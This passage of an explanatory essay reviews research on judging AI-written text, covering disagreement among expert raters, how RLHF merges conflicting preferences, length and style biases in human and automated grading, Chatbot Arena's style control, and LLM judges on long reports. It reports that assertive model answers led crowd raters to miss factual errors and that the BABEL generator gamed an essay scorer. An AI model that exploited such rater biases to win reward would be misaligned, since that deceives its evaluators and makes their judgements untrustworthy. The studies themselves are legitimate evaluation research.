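Experts agreed with each other far more than general readers did, whose kappa of 0.08 for prompted text is barely above chance. The general readers' lean towards AI is still statistically clear because the study has thousands of their judgements, but it doesn't help much in predicting what any one of them will choose next. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because ordinary readers have diverse tastes, but careless reading would also lower kappa.

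The fine-tuned condition also helps to address the concern that experts in *Art or Artifice?* may have agreed mainly because they could recognise the models' style. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. With the usual signs of AI writing mostly gone, the experts were more evenly split between human and AI, yet their agreement on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, so they must have been responding to something else that they valued in common.

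The experts may share this standard because of their training. They came from leading US writing programmes, where students spend years discussing each other's work and may learn a shared taste, much as examiners learn an examination board's scale. Experts from another literary tradition might agree with each other just as well but choose different excerpts. The excerpts are also very short, so the results cannot show whether the experts would agree about plot or structure in a novel.

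*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers evidence that experts and lay readers look for different things in stories. It combines five public datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, including critics, students and lay people. The researchers estimated how strongly 17 measurable features of a story, such as coherence and average sentence length, predicted each reader's preferences. The readers formed two groups. The mostly non-expert group prioritized readability and textual richness, while the mostly expert group cared more about how themes develop, rhetorical variety and how emotion changes through the story.

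These groups resemble the schools of thought among the 53 essay readers, but the clustering method limits what we can conclude from them. A clustering program can divide readers into groups even when their tastes vary gradually, and it can only use the features that researchers measured. A reader who values an unexpected ending may appear to value changes in emotion because unexpected endings often contain them. Still, such differences could explain why some studies find AI fiction better than human fiction and others find it worse. If one study recruits mainly critics and another mainly lay readers, they can reach opposite results about the same stories.

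### Three editors and the word "slop"

Experts in the same profession can give unrelated verdicts. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define "slop", the popular term for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. They reduced the definitions to seven kinds of flaw: low information density, irrelevance, factual error, bias, repetitive structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. "Bias" here includes a missing point of view where the text needs one.

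Three professional copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, read news articles averaging 871 words and answers to search queries averaging 55 words. People wrote some of the articles and language models wrote the rest. The editors judged whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled the flaws. To measure agreement, all three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers.

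On the overall label, the three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. For the news articles alone, they were −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29. With 45 articles, the standard error is about 0.15, so even 0.29 is not clearly different from zero.

Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa comes out lower when a label is uncommon, and the editors called only 36% of texts slop on average. The researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC₁, which rare labels affect less. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 across all texts. At a rate of 36%, those values mean that two editors gave the same label to roughly 50% to 57% of texts. Two editors labeling at random at that rate would agree on 54%, so the label's rarity doesn't fully explain the low kappas.

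The editors seemed to agree better about where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlighting overlapped with another's, but the calculation gives a perfect score whenever neither editor highlighted anything in the text being compared. The two editors with the highest overlap also highlighted the least, at about four and six passages per article, while the third highlighted nearly thirteen. Much of the 80% may therefore come from text that both editors left unmarked.

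The researchers also tested which flaws predicted each editor's verdict. Low density, irrelevance, factual error and bias were significant predictors for one editor, only low density was for another, and no flaw was for the last. When all editors and texts were pooled, each of the seven flaws made the label more likely, and irrelevance was the strongest predictor.

These profiles, like those of Hwang and colleagues' experts, may not reflect different standards, because each is based on only about 110 texts. The last editor's pattern could come from inconsistent marking, a standard outside the seven categories, or too little data.

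The editors gave their overall verdict before marking any flaws, so an editor who had just called an article slop may have searched harder for faults to justify the label. For news, the number of highlighted passages correlated with the verdict at 0.70, but the flaws may have led to the verdict, the verdict may have prompted a search for flaws, or both.

### Do narrower questions help?

Asking experts narrower questions does not guarantee that they will agree. Even after the copy-editors had discussed the categories in three rounds of calibration, kappa for the seven flaws ranged only from 0.01 for tone to 0.18 for factual error. AC₁ was much higher for some flaws, reaching 0.75 for factual error, partly because the editors agreed that most texts did not contain the flaw. In the experiment with famous authors' styles, experts agreed more about style than about quality when the models were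 prompted, but less when the models were fine-tuned. Deciding whether a tone suits its audience, or whether a story is coherent, may take as much personal judgement as deciding whether the text is good.

Even so, narrower questions can show where a disagreement begins. The two copy-editors whose overall verdicts had a kappa of −0.12 reached 0.51 on whether a text contained factual errors and 0.37 on whether it was low in information. They agreed more on each of the seven flaws than on the overall label. The individual values are uncertain with only 55 texts, but the pattern suggests that these two editors often noticed the same faults and disagreed about whether they were serious enough to condemn the text.

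The overall labels alone would have hidden this. A researcher who saw only the −0.12 might have replaced one of the editors or trained both to spot errors, when they needed a rule for how many errors a good article may contain. That rule would have to come from somebody's standards, because it can't be derived from the answers about individual flaws. In the 1961 study, readers who cared most about ideas could have agreed with those who cared most about mechanics on every spelling mistake in a paper and still given it a different grade.

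## What happens when conflicting judgements are merged into one score?

A training run needs one reward for each report, even when experts disagree about it. Developers usually merge the verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score r. The probability that a rater picks text A over text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

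Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. To fit the model, a developer collects choices and finds the scores that make those choices most probable. A reward model uses a neural network to produce the scores, so it can also score texts nobody has compared. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the network supplies the reward.

### One score for everybody

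The formula includes the texts but not the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that preferences are never circular, that a single number determines them, and that they do not depend on who is judging.

The model can still fit data in which experts disagree, but it treats the disagreement as random. If 70% of experts prefer A to B, the model scores A 0.85 higher than B and assumes that each expert would pick A 70% of the time. If 70% also prefer B to C, A scores 1.69 higher than C, which implies that experts would pick A over C 84% of the time. Treating disagreement as random is reasonable if the experts share a standard and apply it imprecisely.

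### How often could a perfect judge match an expert?

Suppose the reports have a true order, and each rater matches it on a proportion p of pairs, with mistakes independent of other raters' mistakes. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

OpenScholar's experts agreed 68% of the time, which implies that p is 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A judge that always picked the true order would match one of these experts only 80% of the time, but it would match the majority of three experts 90% of the time and the majority of five 94% of the time. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates a similar rise for ratings of how safe streets look in photographs, where the highest correlation any model could reach was 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.78 with ten.

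Because of this ceiling, match rates from different studies are hard to compare. Hwang and colleagues list judge-expert agreement of 71.3% for DeepResearch Bench, where experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time, and 75% for ResearchQA, where experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. If both studies compared the judge with single experts, the formula implies that the DeepResearch Bench judge was more accurate despite its lower match rate, with 85% of pairs right compared with 80% for the ResearchQA judge.

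The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If experts are always right on half the pairs and right 60% of the time on the rest, they agree on 76%. The formula gives a ceiling of 86%, but a perfect judge would match an expert only 80% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a looser limit that doesn't require raters to make mistakes independently. It assumes only that when one rater is right, the others are at least as likely to be right as usual. The average accuracy of raters on a large panel then cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate, which is 82% when they agree 68% of the time.

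All of this assumes that the reports have a true order. Suppose instead that on every pair, 80% of experts firmly prefer one report and 20% firmly prefer the other. Two experts still agree 68% of the time, but nobody has made a mistake. The 80% ceiling now applies only to a judge that gives everyone the same verdict, because a judge given each expert's standard could match every choice.

In SciArena's repeated votes, experts agreed with each other 82% of the time, so a single common verdict could match their votes at most roughly 90% of the time. Experts agreed with their own earlier votes 94% of the time, which implies that a judge that knew each expert's lasting preferences could reach about 97% at most.

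### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three experts rank three reports. One ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Each report wins three of its six comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal. The model predicts an even split on every pair, although the experts split two to one. If training uses these scores as rewards, it will not favour any of the three reports, even though every expert has a clear favourite.

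The result also depends on which pairs the experts compare. If the developer has them compare A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the model gives A the top score and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, even though two of the three experts prefer C.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving exact ties aside, scores can agree with every majority preference between two texts only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In a simulation with random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three texts, about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of texts grows.

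The proof assumes that experts rank texts at random, or that their preference for better texts stays within fixed limits. If three experts ranked eight reports at random, about 3 of the 56 possible sets of three reports would form a cycle on average. Experts who share a standard should produce fewer cycles. A cycle among mediocre reports does not harm best-of-n sampling if all the experts agree on which report is best.

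A single LLM judge can produce cycles when a developer asks it for many comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that the model may be switching between several orderings, each internally consistent. Replacing a panel of experts with one LLM judge therefore doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking.

### Mild majorities and strong minorities

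Pooling also loses information about how strongly experts feel. Suppose 70% of experts favour a long report over a short one by 1 unit, and 30% favour the short one by 3 units. Each expert chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, so the long report wins with probability

0.7 × sigmoid(1) + 0.3 × sigmoid(−3) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

The pooled model gives the long report a lead of 0.10, but the experts' average utility is 0.2 units higher for the short report (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2). The sigmoid flattens out, so a preference three times as strong raises an expert's chance of picking their favourite only from 73% to 95%. More consistent experts would make the problem worse. If they always chose their favourite, the long report would win 70% of the time and it would be impossible to tell from their choices how strong their preferences were.

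Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled scores as those of a "mythical user". They measure the damage by dividing the highest average utility a policy could achieve by the average utility that training delivers. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how closely users' choices follow them. At β = 5, a user with the strongest possible preference picks the favourite more than 99% of the time. At this β, if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. RLHF's guarantee is weaker, but its ratio stays below about 6.4 if training can move the policy any distance from its starting point. If training must keep the policy close to that point, as developers commonly require, RLHF's worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with β.

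These are worst cases that Gölz and colleagues constructed for their proofs, so typical losses could be much smaller. Whether average utility is the right target for reports is also debatable. A unit of utility in this model measures how consistently an expert chooses, and a careful reader may choose consistently without caring much about the result. Adding up units across experts assumes that a unit means the same thing for each expert.

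### The hidden voting rule

Pooling choices from people with different standards amounts to holding an election. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies the voting rule. The paper studies "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criteria the rater had in mind.

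They prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks texts by their Borda count, which is the probability that raters prefer a text to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. At the best fit, the model's predicted number of wins for each text equals that text's actual number of wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a text that won more often must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can give each text any score. A real reward model has limited data and must score similar texts alike, so its ranking may differ from the Borda ranking.

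*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, while three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score. But without green, blue would beat red by three to two. When texts are scored this way, adding an unpopular one can therefore reverse the order of two others.

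Red may still be a reasonable choice, because nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. A developer who wants reports that most readers find acceptable might choose the Borda count deliberately. When judging fiction, the Borda count could favour stories that everyone finds fairly good over stories that some experts love and others dislike.

The rule also rewards tactical voting. If blue's three supporters pretended to prefer green to red, blue would win 6 comparisons, green 5 and red 4. Experts who know that their choices will train a model could do the same with reports.

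*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that fitted scores can contradict majorities even when raters compare every pair equally often, as they do with the colours. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest that RLHF works well in practice despite failing such basic tests because it passes some of them under milder conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the condition as having a single evaluator label each pair, which excludes datasets that keep several experts' verdicts on the same pair.

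Whether pooling judgements does harm depends largely on the kind of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every text, the fitted scores rank texts by average utility. The harm comes from divisive texts. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on the users' pooled choices mentions the grants less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly. But the researchers also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous.

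No algorithm that uses only comparisons can always avoid this problem, even with unlimited data. In the example of the long and short reports, the long one wins 52.6% of choices, but it would win the same percentage if every expert favoured it by 0.10 units.

### Keeping the spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each text. One version predicts a mean and a spread, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons, without data on who made each choice. If the spread is wide, hidden context probably matters for that text.

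The test used short chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half the data and the more harmless one in the other half, but the training data did not label which half each comparison came from. When the mean-and-spread model was trained on helpfulness alone, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in its predicted scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone and fell to 53% for the two combined, so the model had detected the conflict.

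The researchers then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The cautious versions in the table ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each answer's predicted scores instead of the average.

| Reward model trained on both halves | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
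|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers also made the choice cautious. Caution suits safety, where a harmful answer does more damage than a dull one. It could penalise originality in reports and stories, because an unusual argument or style may also divide experts. The spread of scores also doesn't show why a text is divisive, because two groups with opposite standards can produce the same wide spread as one group of careless readers.

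### Modelling each expert

If the developer records who made each choice, the reward model can learn individual standards. *TIGER* (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters of research ideas, two researchers with PhDs and three LLMs. For every rater, the model trained on that rater's own judgements predicted their ordering better than the other four models did. This is consistent with lasting differences in standards, but two human raters provide little evidence of how much experts differ in general.

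The two researchers rated 2,000 ideas each. Hwang and colleagues' experts earned $31 an hour on average. At their pace and pay rate, one expert would need more than 500 hours to judge 2,000 reports, at a cost of about $16,000.

Other methods need less data from each person. *PEBS* (2026) starts from a shared reward model and adjusts for how each rater uses a 100-point scale, pulling the adjustments for different raters towards each other. This corrects for raters who are harsh or lenient, or who use only part of the scale, but it doesn't help when two experts rank the same reports in opposite orders. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few reward functions that all raters share and gives each rater their own weights. This would suit the essay readers of 1961 if one function represented ideas and another mechanics. The method needs only a few weights for each rater, but it can't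 represent a standard that the shared functions leave out.

Choices between two texts may not be enough to discover such groups if the raters' identities weren't recorded. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of rater, and that rankings of three or more texts are necessary. Hwang and colleagues' gold, silver and bronze medals provide such rankings, but converting them into separate pairs discards some information.

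Predicting how a person will rate a personalised answer is also difficult in practice. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained small reward models to predict these ratings, but the rank correlation reached only about 0.3. Strong LLM judges did about as well. These models predicted a general rating instead of learning each user's taste, so the result is stronger evidence against using a single judge for everyone than against modelling users individually.

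Even with accurate models of individual experts, the developer must decide how to combine their predictions. If one model predicts that an expert will love a report and another predicts that a colleague will dislike it, training still requires a single score, unless the policy writes a different report for each reader. The developer could use the average, the lowest score or some other rule. The advantage over Bradley–Terry pooling is that the developer chooses the rule knowingly and can change it without collecting new data.

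Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a score. It trains a policy to win as many pairwise comparisons as possible against its strongest opponent. For the three reports in the cycle, the best strategy is to write each one a third of the time, so every expert sometimes gets their favourite. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's worst-case loss of average utility is as small as any method can guarantee when each user makes one comparison. But with the long and short reports, it would always write the long one, which wins 52.6% of choices, so it doesn't recover the strength of preferences either.

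### When one average is enough

A single average is easier to defend when the aim is to rank systems. A university library choosing one research assistant for all its users needs one ranking. Careless mistakes on individual reports largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, and a strict expert does not distort the ranking if they are equally strict with every system. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences to rank systems, but not to judge single reports. Keeping only the pairs on which both experts agreed raised tau-b between the experts and the benchmark to 0.60 for whole systems but only to 0.36 within questions, so report-level scores remain weak even when disagreement is removed.

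However, averaging does not cancel differences in standards. Suppose one group of experts prefers system X to system Y on 90% of questions and another group prefers X on 20%. If 60% of the panel belongs to the first group, X wins 62% of comparisons. If only 30% does, X wins 41% and ranks below Y, although neither system has changed. The average is useful only if the panel resembles the people who will use the system.

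The ranking also depends on which models are compared and how often. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers, fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. It also shows new and highly ranked models more often. Their paper proves that such uneven pairings can rank a model first even when its average utility is much lower than another's.

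Publishing each expert group's win rates beside the average would reveal a split like the one between X and Y with almost no extra work. Hwang and colleagues likewise encourage benchmark builders to report disagreements. For a leaderboard, publishing these win rates and using a balanced set of comparisons are probably enough. A training run needs more, because the policy is trained only on the reward, and disagreement published beside the reward doesn't affect it. At a minimum, developers should record which expert made each choice, since they cannot reliably model individual standards without that record. The experiments on distributions and individual raters used chatbot answers and research ideas, so it is uncertain how much these methods would improve rewards for full reports.

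## Do length and style sway human readers?

Xu and colleagues' experts chose the longer answer in 68% of pairs. They may have been rewarding completeness, or the longer answers may only have looked more thorough. Most evidence on length is consistent with both explanations, because writers with more to say usually write more.

### Separating length from content

Suppose a report presents ten findings in 2,000 words, and a researcher writes two 3,000-word versions of it. The padded version restates the same ten findings, and the fuller version adds five more that the reader needs. Readers who prefer the padded version to the original have a length bias, since it takes longer to read and tells them nothing new. Readers who prefer the fuller version to the padded one are responding to content, since the two are equally long. The researcher must also keep accuracy, formatting and tone the same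 in all three versions and assign them to readers at random.

Even a large number of votes on ordinary texts cannot replace this experiment. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same set of choices. The votes therefore may not show whether a feature contributes to quality or merely accompanies it.

### Word counts and essay grades

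In 2005 the SAT, a US college admission test, added a 25-minute essay. Two readers each graded it from 1 to 6, and the score was the sum of their grades. Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked at more than 50 sample essays published by the College Board, which runs the test. According to Salon (2005), he found a striking correlation between length and score. He claimed that anyone who graded the essays by length, without reading them, would be right more than 90% of the time. In *New SAT*, an opinion piece for the *Los Angeles Times*, he added that one essay with a perfect 6 had the wrong year for the attack on Fort Sumter, and that the scorers' guide allowed such errors.

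Kobrin, Deng and Shaw of the College Board answered with a much larger sample in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* They analysed 2,820 essays and found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score, so length explained 39% of the variation in scores. If word count and score both roughly followed a bell curve, the longer of two random essays would get the higher score about 71% of the time, close to the 68% for Xu and colleagues' experts. Predicting scores from word count alone leaves a typical error of about 1.4 points on the 12-point scale, compared with 1.7 if every essay is assigned the average score. Perelman's samples included the essays used to train graders, which probably illustrate each grade clearly. Leaving out borderline cases would strengthen the correlation.

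Kobrin and colleagues argue that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, which graders are supposed to reward. They mention a 220-word essay that scored 11 out of 12. However, the correlation between length and score cannot show whether graders rewarded the development or the length.

More suggestively, Kobrin and colleagues found that essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 points and the others 5.3. Adjusting for word count narrowed the gap to 7.2 against 6.5. When two essays have the same number of words, handwriting and spacing largely determine which one reaches the second page, so some graders may have been influenced by how long an essay looked. The adjustment may also have missed part of the effect of word count, particularly if that effect is not linear. They call for experiments with essays that use the same examples and differ only in length.

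Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, attributes the strong link between essay length and score to time limits. Length explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores for 25-minute essays, about 20% when students have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. For a set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it explained 1.7%. Part of this drop may occur because students with enough time tend to write the length requested, and length can't explain much if it hardly varies. But in 25 minutes, length also shows how quickly a student can find something to say. A language model can produce thousands of words on almost any subject, so the length of its report is weaker evidence of ability.

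*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) combined a correlational study with an experiment. The essays, which averaged 311 words, were written in English by upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. In the correlational study, highly trained raters gave longer essays higher scores, even after controlling for the students' English proficiency. In the experiment, 84 trainee teachers rated a selection of essays whose professional scores did not vary with length. The trainees tended to undervalue length compared with the professionals.

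This experiment treats the professional scores as the true quality of the essays. If those scores are accurate, trainees who mark down long essays are failing to credit well-developed arguments. But if the professionals overrate long essays, a long essay is weaker than a short one with the same score, and the trainees are right to mark it down. Holding a quality score constant isolates the effect of length only if length has not already influenced that score.

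### Perelman's nonsense essays

Software designed to match human grades can also pick up a preference for length. ETS, the test publisher behind the 1961 study of essay readers, scores essays with a program called e-rater. It measures features such as vocabulary and grammar and combines them in a weighted sum, with weights chosen to match human scores. To assess organisation and development, it uses the number of paragraphs and their average length.

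In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes a program he wrote with three students to exploit such measures. BABEL takes up to three keywords and produces mostly grammatical nonsense full of rare words. In one essay, it called theatre "the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to an ETS practice website for the GRE, a graduate admission test. They all scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. These results don't isolate the effect of length, because all 38 essays used rare words and some lower-scoring ones may have been just as long.

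ETS's researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 106,000 BABEL essays for *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* and conceded that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater scored them somewhat lower, but still far too high. The researchers defend e-rater on the grounds that in high-stakes tests, expert raters rescore any essay on which it and a human differ widely. They also built a detector that correctly separated BABEL essays from students' essays in all 41,260 test cases.

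Perelman replies that no student could use BABEL in an examination, but students can learn to pad their essays and memorise rare words, and he doubts that the detector would catch them. An earlier ETS experiment, which Cahill and colleagues summarise, offers some reassurance about rare words. When up to 5% of the words in an essay were replaced with longer, rarer synonyms, 80% to 90% of essays kept the same e-rater score.

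People easily recognise BABEL essays as nonsense, so the high scores these essays get from automated scorers are not direct evidence of human bias. In ordinary student essays, length and rare vocabulary often accompany good writing, so a program trained on human grades can reward them even when the writing is bad. AI-written essays cause a milder version of this problem. ETS reports that human raters scored them lower than e-rater did.

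### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers written by language models. Some hidden instructions asked the models to respond cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively, and others asked for short, simple words, or for long words and technical terms. The tasks were article summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, so the answers were far shorter than research reports. One group of crowd workers marked errors and another rated overall quality. A third group's ratings of assertiveness and complexity confirmed that the instructions had worked.

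The instructions also changed the content of the answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table gives the percentage of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
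|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers' percentages come from about 60 answers per row, with standard errors of around 5 points, and the researchers knew what they were testing. Even so, the crowd found fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers found, if anything, more. Complexity had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowd marked. The crowd found both assertive and complex answers less repetitive than the researchers did.

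Lack of time may explain much of this. The crowd workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both answers, check them for several kinds of error and look up any doubtful facts. Readers with more time or knowledge might be harder to mislead.

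In a study by Hosking and colleagues, overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, though better answers may just sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did. Raters also liked longer answers until repetition became a problem. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. The researchers consider this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

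Asking raters about specific errors does not remove the influence of their general impression. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong question. Crowd workers correctly called these answers irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors and contradictions in them, although answering the wrong question causes neither. Wu and Aji found in *Style Over Substance* that raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made LLM judges' evaluations more accurate but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

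### How Chatbot Arena controls for style

Chatbot Arena has far more votes than these experiments, but its voters compare whatever the models happen to write. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the leaderboard, describes a statistical correction. For each pair of answers, LMSYS counts the tokens, headings, bold passages and list items. It then expresses each difference as a proportion of the total:

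(count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives about 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. After normalising these values to make them comparable, LMSYS adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold)

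The regression estimates the four style coefficients and all the models' scores together from the same votes, so a model's score indicates how it would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. If one normalised unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer wins 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. An answer with one more unit of lists wins only 51% of the time.

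Several models were so close that small corrections moved them many places. The table shows their overall ranks in August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

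The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell, and Claude 3 Opus rose six places. On hard prompts, Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

The length coefficient may partly reflect answer quality as well as bias. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient may likewise include effects of correctness and completeness, which the regression does not measure. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. In such cases, style control could penalise a model for being thorough.

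The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since extended the method. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the regression, and Arena announced that it would offer this correction in all categories. It also warned that positive answers might really be better, a weakness shared by the length analysis. The controls have changed, so anyone quoting an Arena rank should say which ones it includes. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for length, formatting and how long answers take to load.

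### What is missing for experts and long reports

The experiments on tone and the votes on formatting come from crowds, so they cannot show how much specialists would be swayed. Evidence from experts and trained raters mostly concerns length, and the texts are short. The SAT essays averaged 290 words, far shorter than a typical research report. Experience does not always reduce the effect of length. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two comparisons in which experienced raters' scores followed essay length slightly more closely than novices' did.

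Longer texts could make the bias stronger or weaker. An expert who can't check every claim in a report may rely more on its headings and confident tone. But padding takes up more of the reader's time in a long report, and the copy-editors who judged "slop" were more likely to give a text that label when they found it low in information. Hwang and colleagues put all their reports into one format, which removes most differences in formatting but leaves length and tone uncontrolled.

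None of these studies gave experts full-length reports that differed only in length or style. The experiment with original, padded and fuller versions could do this if each expert saw only one version of any report.

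## Do LLM judges match experts on long texts?

Experts are too slow and costly to score every report in a training run, so developers usually use an LLM judge. Chen and colleagues tested how well such judges match experts on LongJudgeBench, whose texts average about 9,250 tokens. They tested eight judges (seven models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning) with four kinds of prompt each. The 32 combinations matched the experts' verdicts 56.4% of the time on average. Only 12 passed 60%, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4%.

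### What the judges had to match

LongJudgeBench combines six sets of texts. The people who judged them were looking for different things.

| Texts | Who judged them | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports, Chinese | Three experts per report | Comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions, readability |
| Research reports, Chinese and English | Two annotators with relevant backgrounds | Logical structure, presentation, bias |
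| Scientific surveys | Two computer science researchers | Structure and content, ranked separately |
| Creative writing | Three trained annotators | Creativity, style, emotional resonance |
| Long reasoning analyses | At least two annotators | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Medical systematic reviews | Eight graduate students | Insight |

Chen and colleagues took five of the sets from earlier benchmarks and built the bilingual one, RealDeepResearch, themselves. Four AI systems each wrote reports on 40 research tasks, from four versions of each prompt. One version contained hidden logical flaws and superficial appeals to authority. The 640 reports keep their original tables, figures and layout.

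The plain prompt asks the judge only for a verdict, such as an overall score from 0 to 10. The other prompts add a rubric, a reference, or both. Where people had scored reports one at a time, Chen and colleagues converted the scores into pairwise verdicts between reports on the same task.

The plain prompt doesn't specify which qualities the experts scored. The annotators of RealDeepResearch, for instance, did not check facts in detail, so a judge that marked down a well-organised report for factual errors could lose accuracy there even if its verdict was reasonable.

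### Is 56% better than guessing?

Chen and colleagues describe the average as only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. But under their exact-match rule for ties, guessing scores below 50% on any set that includes ties. The rule also puts judges that score each report separately out of 10 at a disadvantage, because they will often give two reports the same score.

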